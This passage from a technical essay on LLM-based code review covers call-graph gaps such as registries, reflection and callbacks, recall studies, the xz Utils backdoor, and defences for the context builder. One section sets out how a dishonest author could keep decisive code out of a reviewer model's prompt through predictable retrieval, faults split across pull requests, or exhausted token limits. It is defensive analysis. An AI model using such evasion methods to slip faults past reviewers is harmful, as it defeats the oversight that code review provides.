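|---|---|---|
| Dynamic dispatch | The checkout calls rule.apply(user), and several classes have an apply method | The method depends on which object rule holds at run time |
| Reflection | The program builds a function's name as text, then looks the function up | The name doesn't exist until the program runs |
| Registration under a name | RULES[settings.price_rule](user) | The function and its caller share only a table and a string |
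| Framework callback | A web framework calls a function when a customer opens a page | The call is in the framework's code, outside the repository |
| Generated code | A build step writes the file that calls discount | The file doesn't exist when the parser runs |
| Build script | A script picks one of two versions of rates.py for the release | The parser skips the script, so the graph may lead to the wrong load_rate |
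| Call between services | A separate billing program requests the discount over the network | The caller is in another repository, perhaps in another language |

*Do you have 5 min?* (Samhi, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a callback in Spring, a Java framework. If a programmer marks a method with @PostConstruct, Spring calls it after creating an object of that class. The program's own code never calls the method, so an ordinary call graph omits it, along with any code that only this method uses.

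An analyser could avoid these gaps by assuming that an unresolved call might reach any function. In a project with 5,000 functions, each such call would add 5,000 edges, nearly all of them false. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto on program analysis, argues that all practical whole-program tools deliberately leave out some language features, because modelling them fully would make the results useless. It defends this compromise but argues that researchers should state what their tools omit and compare the results with what programs do when they run.

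### How many calls static graphs miss

The best-known measurement for Python comes from *PyCG* (2021), which describes a tool that tracks which functions each variable could hold. The tool ignores both code that a program creates from text and the effects of getattr, Python's usual function for looking up an attribute by name. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) points out that PyCG passed 103 of 112 small tests (92 percent) but had a recall of only 70 percent on five real applications.

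Small tests represent real programs poorly. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) found in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* that only 2.9 percent of the missing edges in real Java programs matched a pattern from a suite of small tests. Most of the others came from interactions among a program, its libraries and its frameworks. This is a reason for caution about *CPyGraph* (2026), which reports 100 percent recall on its own test set but passes the same number of PyCG's small tests as PyCG does.

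The 70 percent figure may be too high, because it relies on call graphs that a researcher drew by hand. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) ran two of the five applications and recorded the calls. In one, Sublist3r, the hand-drawn graph lacked 21 of the 87 direct calls recorded. The paper also cites a comparison on 39 Python projects, in which PyCG's graphs contained 49 percent of the recorded calls. Most of the calls PyCG missed were on built-in types such as lists, and a reviewer rarely needs to see those calls.

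Recall varies in other languages. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 88.4 percent on real Java programs. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found much lower recall, 21 to 67 percent of the methods that ran, even for tools that link a call to every version of a method that a class or its subclasses define. Android apps depend heavily on callbacks, which probably explains much of the difference. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) found that recall varied widely between JavaScript programs.

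All of these tools do more analysis than name matching, which tools like Codebase-Memory use. Name matching could do worse on some calls and better on others, since a guess based on a method's name sometimes links a call to the right method when a stricter tool finds nothing.

Which calls are missing can matter more than how many. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested a system that uses Joern's graph to decide whether a program can reach a piece of code. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the system classified 123 of 134 functions as unreachable. When the researchers ran asciinema, 113 of those 123 functions executed.

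Restoring four edges would have connected 50 of the 113. Three of the four came from code much like the RULES table. In that code, asciinema stores a class for each command and later uses the one the user asked for. In Sublist3r, the system judged 24 functions unreachable, but 19 of them ran. The two programs are not typical, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose them from cases where Joern and the hand-drawn graphs disagreed. But they show how a single table of functions can keep a reviewer from seeing a large part of a program.

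### When the author wants the reviewer to miss something

Average recall is a poor measure of retrieval when an author is trying to hide a fault. If a call graph contains 88 percent of a program's calls, an honest change will usually involve those calls, but a dishonest author can deliberately use the 12 percent that are missing.

An author who can predict what the context builder retrieves could put the decisive code where the builder doesn't look. The author could also spread a fault over several functions or pull requests that each look harmless, or use the limits on search depth and tokens to keep the relevant code out of the prompt. In each case the reviewer model receives a prompt that looks complete.

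The best-known public case of crucial material being kept outside the normal source code is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported it on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the project's trust had hidden the malicious code in binary files that looked like test data. The build instructions that activated it were in the release archives but not in the project's public repository. On some Linux systems, the backdoor gave the attacker a way into the program that handles remote logins.

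A reviewer who read every line of C code in the repository would not have found the backdoor. A graph of that code would not have included it, and no pull request showed the altered build instructions. Freund found it by investigating why logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual.

### Telling the reviewer which calls are unresolved

The cheapest defence is to replace "no callers" with a more accurate statement. For the discount change, the context builder could print:

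```text
CALLERS FOUND FOR discount: none
STORED FOR LATER USE: discounts.py registers discount in RULES
UNRESOLVED CALL THAT READS RULES: checkout.py
  rate = RULES[settings.price_rule](user)
  total = price * (1 - rate)
```

The builder only has to detect that the program stores the function in a table and that another line calls something from the same table. It doesn't need the contents of the settings file. Large projects may contain thousands of unresolved calls, so the builder should list only those with some connection to the changed function.

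Rafieian and colleagues made three Java analysers issue warnings of this kind. Their system, CGRizz, works as follows:

1. It runs a set of programs and finds calls that took place but are missing from the analyser's graph.
2. For each missing call, a language model suggests which pattern in the program caused the miss and which part of the analyser failed to handle it.
3. The system accepts the explanation only if a monitor detects the pattern in the running program, a small test reproduces the miss, and a warning inserted in the analyser appears at the expected point.
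4. It keeps the warnings in the analyser, which can then flag the same patterns in new programs without running them.

Rafieian and colleagues estimate that the warnings covered 74 to 92 percent of the missing edges in programs that the system had not learned from, depending on the analyser. In a direct test on eight further programs, the warnings covered 23 of 29 causes. The researchers didn't measure false alarms, because a warning with no observed missing call could still be right about a call that no run had triggered. They acknowledge that some warnings appear in places too general to be informative. Warnings beside every function would probably be useless to a reviewer model.

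Simpler warning rules can miss the important cases. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski changed a verdict from "not reachable" to "unknown" if, for example, the function had a private name or no connections in the graph. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five about security warnings, all of which were in code that ran. The rule is based mainly on the function and its file, while the missing edge was often several calls away. It wouldn't flag `discount` either, because that function has an ordinary name and a known call to `load_rate`.

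### Treating unexplained indirection as a finding

A context builder can also compare the code graph before and after a change. If a pull request replaces a direct call to discount with a lookup in RULES, the graph loses an edge even though the program still calls discount. The reviewer can then ask why the author needed the lookup. An honest author can usually explain it in a sentence, which is also useful documentation.

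Much indirection is avoidable. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent 47 missing call-graph edges from real programs and asked it to rewrite the code so that the analyser could follow the calls. It succeeded in 30 cases, meaning that the edge appeared and the program passed tests that another agent had written. In one program, it replaced a reflective lookup of a stored value with an ordinary method call, which restored four edges. The other 17 cases depended on library functions that the agent couldn't safely replace, or on behaviour that no analyser could determine without running the program.

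It makes more sense to question only new indirection than to object to every lookup, which would annoy anyone working on a web framework or a plugin system. New indirection near payments, logins and permissions deserves closer questioning. Comparing the graph before and after a change still can't catch an author who uses an existing table. In the registry version of the discount change, the pull request removes only the division, so the graph stays the same.

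### Adding calls recorded while the program runs

A recording of the program's calls would include the call from checkout.py to discount, however the program found the function. Samhi and colleagues tried a quick version of this on Android apps. They ran each app for five minutes with random taps and other inputs, noted which methods the system had called from outside the app's code, and gave those methods to a static analyser as extra starting points.

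Across 78 apps, the average graph grew from 50,626 to 65,534 nodes, and the number of data flows the analyser found from sensitive sources to risky uses rose from 105 to 152. Samhi and colleagues checked ten of the new flows by hand, and all were real. The static analysis took 77 seconds longer on average, in addition to the five-minute run.

For code review, the recorded calls themselves would be more useful than extra starting points, because the reviewer needs to know that checkout.py is the caller. A unit test that calls discount directly produces an edge from the test, while a test that buys something from the shop produces the edge from checkout.py. Helm and colleagues warn that unit tests can call code in ways that the real program never does, so the builder should label which edges came from tests.

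Recording misses calls that the tests don't trigger. The test script that came with asciinema ran 86 of the 123 functions that the system had judged unreachable, but only two of the five with security warnings. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski had to write further scenarios to run the other three. A dishonest author can keep harmful code inactive during the project's tests, so a clean recording is weak evidence that the change is safe. The team also has to run the pull request's code on an isolated machine, since the code may be malicious.

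### Including build files and checking releases

A context builder should run any code generators before parsing the repository, so that the graph includes the generated files. It should also give the reviewer the build scripts and settings files that mention the changed code. In the shop, the line that sets price_rule to "member" is the only written evidence that the checkout currently uses discount.

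Binary files need different treatment because a language model can't usefully read them in a diff. The reviewer can flag any new binary file and ask how the author made it, and the team can require a script that produces the file from readable input. This would have made the xz test files harder to add without an explanation. However, a project that tests how it handles damaged archives has legitimate reasons to keep some binary files.

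None of this would have shown reviewers the altered build instructions in xz, which were only in the release archives. To catch such a change, someone has to compare each archive with the repository or build the release from the repository. Many projects add generated files to their archives, though, and a small malicious edit can be hard to notice among thousands of generated lines.

### Writing the rules beside the code

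If a function's own file states what the function must do, a reviewer can catch some faults without finding the caller. Winninger (2026) tested this idea in *Steerability via constraints*, an ICML workshop paper, using Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model, as the reviewer. The test program was about 500 lines of Python with 11 planted faults, none of which affected its normal tests.

Winninger prepared two versions of the program that had the same call graph and behaved the same way on the normal tests. The constrained version had stricter types, automatic data checks, and rules in each module's documentation. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the output of a 200-line documentation tool, which lists a module's functions and describes the code that the reviewed function imports.

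| What the reviewer read | Faults found | Precision | Faults spread over several files (3) | Faults that broke a program-wide rule (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary code and documentation tool | 9 of 11 | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| Constrained code | 9 of 11 | 88.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Constrained code and documentation tool | 10 of 11 | 95.7% | 3 | 3 |

The reviewer with both aids found every fault that the reviewer with neither found, plus four more, which raised recall from 54.5 to 90.9 percent. If the aids made no difference, all four differences would favor the same reviewer one time in eight, so the result is suggestive at best.

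Two of the faults show how the aids could help. One function gave wrong results unless its input was sorted, and the test data happened to be sorted. The reviewer caught this only in the constrained version, where the documentation said the input could come in any order. Another function attached scores to the wrong answer letters. The reviewer caught that only when the documentation tool supplied a type definition from another file, which is a very compact form of cross-unit context.

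The comparison may also be uneven. The paper says in one place that the baseline reviewer received the project's general documents, including the rules, and in another that it received only the function. The average baseline prompt was 1,300 characters, which fits the second description better. If the second description is right, the baseline reviewer missed the rule-breaking faults at least partly because its prompt didn't contain the rules.

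The questions in the prompt mattered too. The main test asked about each function several times, with a different question each time. In an earlier test with a single question and eight faults, the reviewer found five faults with neither aid and four with both. Winninger explains that the small model tended to stop after the first problem it noticed, and calls the whole experiment preliminary.

The approach would work well for the discount bug. If Rate were a type the program checked automatically, discount would raise an error the first time a test ran it with realistic data, whether or not any graph contained the edge to checkout.py. But someone has to write the rule before the fault appears. The one fault the reviewer missed in every condition was a line that silently skipped certain records, and the code around it was the same in both versions of the program.

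### Keeping authors from controlling what the reviewer reads

Written rules protect the shop only if the author can't quietly change them. A pull request could remove the division from discount and edit the comment in money.py to define a rate as a number from 0 to 100. The context builder should show the old comment beside the new one, and the reviewer should treat the edit as part of the change.

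The system should also read the main branch's version of any file that controls the review, such as a list of folders to ignore or instructions to the reviewer model, and use the pull request's version only after a person has approved it. It shouldn't decide how thorough a review to run based only on features that the author controls, such as the number of changed lines.

A team can make retrieval harder to predict by reserving part of the token budget for code chosen at random. In the Go experiment by Sun and colleagues, random blocks from the same commit slightly improved the results, so this may reduce accuracy very little. But random selection offers little protection. If the decisive code is one of 200 blocks and the builder picks five at random, the reviewer sees it 2.5 percent of the time. An agentic reviewer is less predictable than a fixed builder, but its searches still start from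 a diff and a description that the author wrote.

Faults spread over several pull requests call for a review that doesn't start from a diff. A team could periodically have a reviewer model examine a whole sensitive module, such as the payment code, as it stands after recent changes. How the author divided the work would then matter much less. Such a review could be expensive and raise many false alarms, as scans of whole projects sometimes have.
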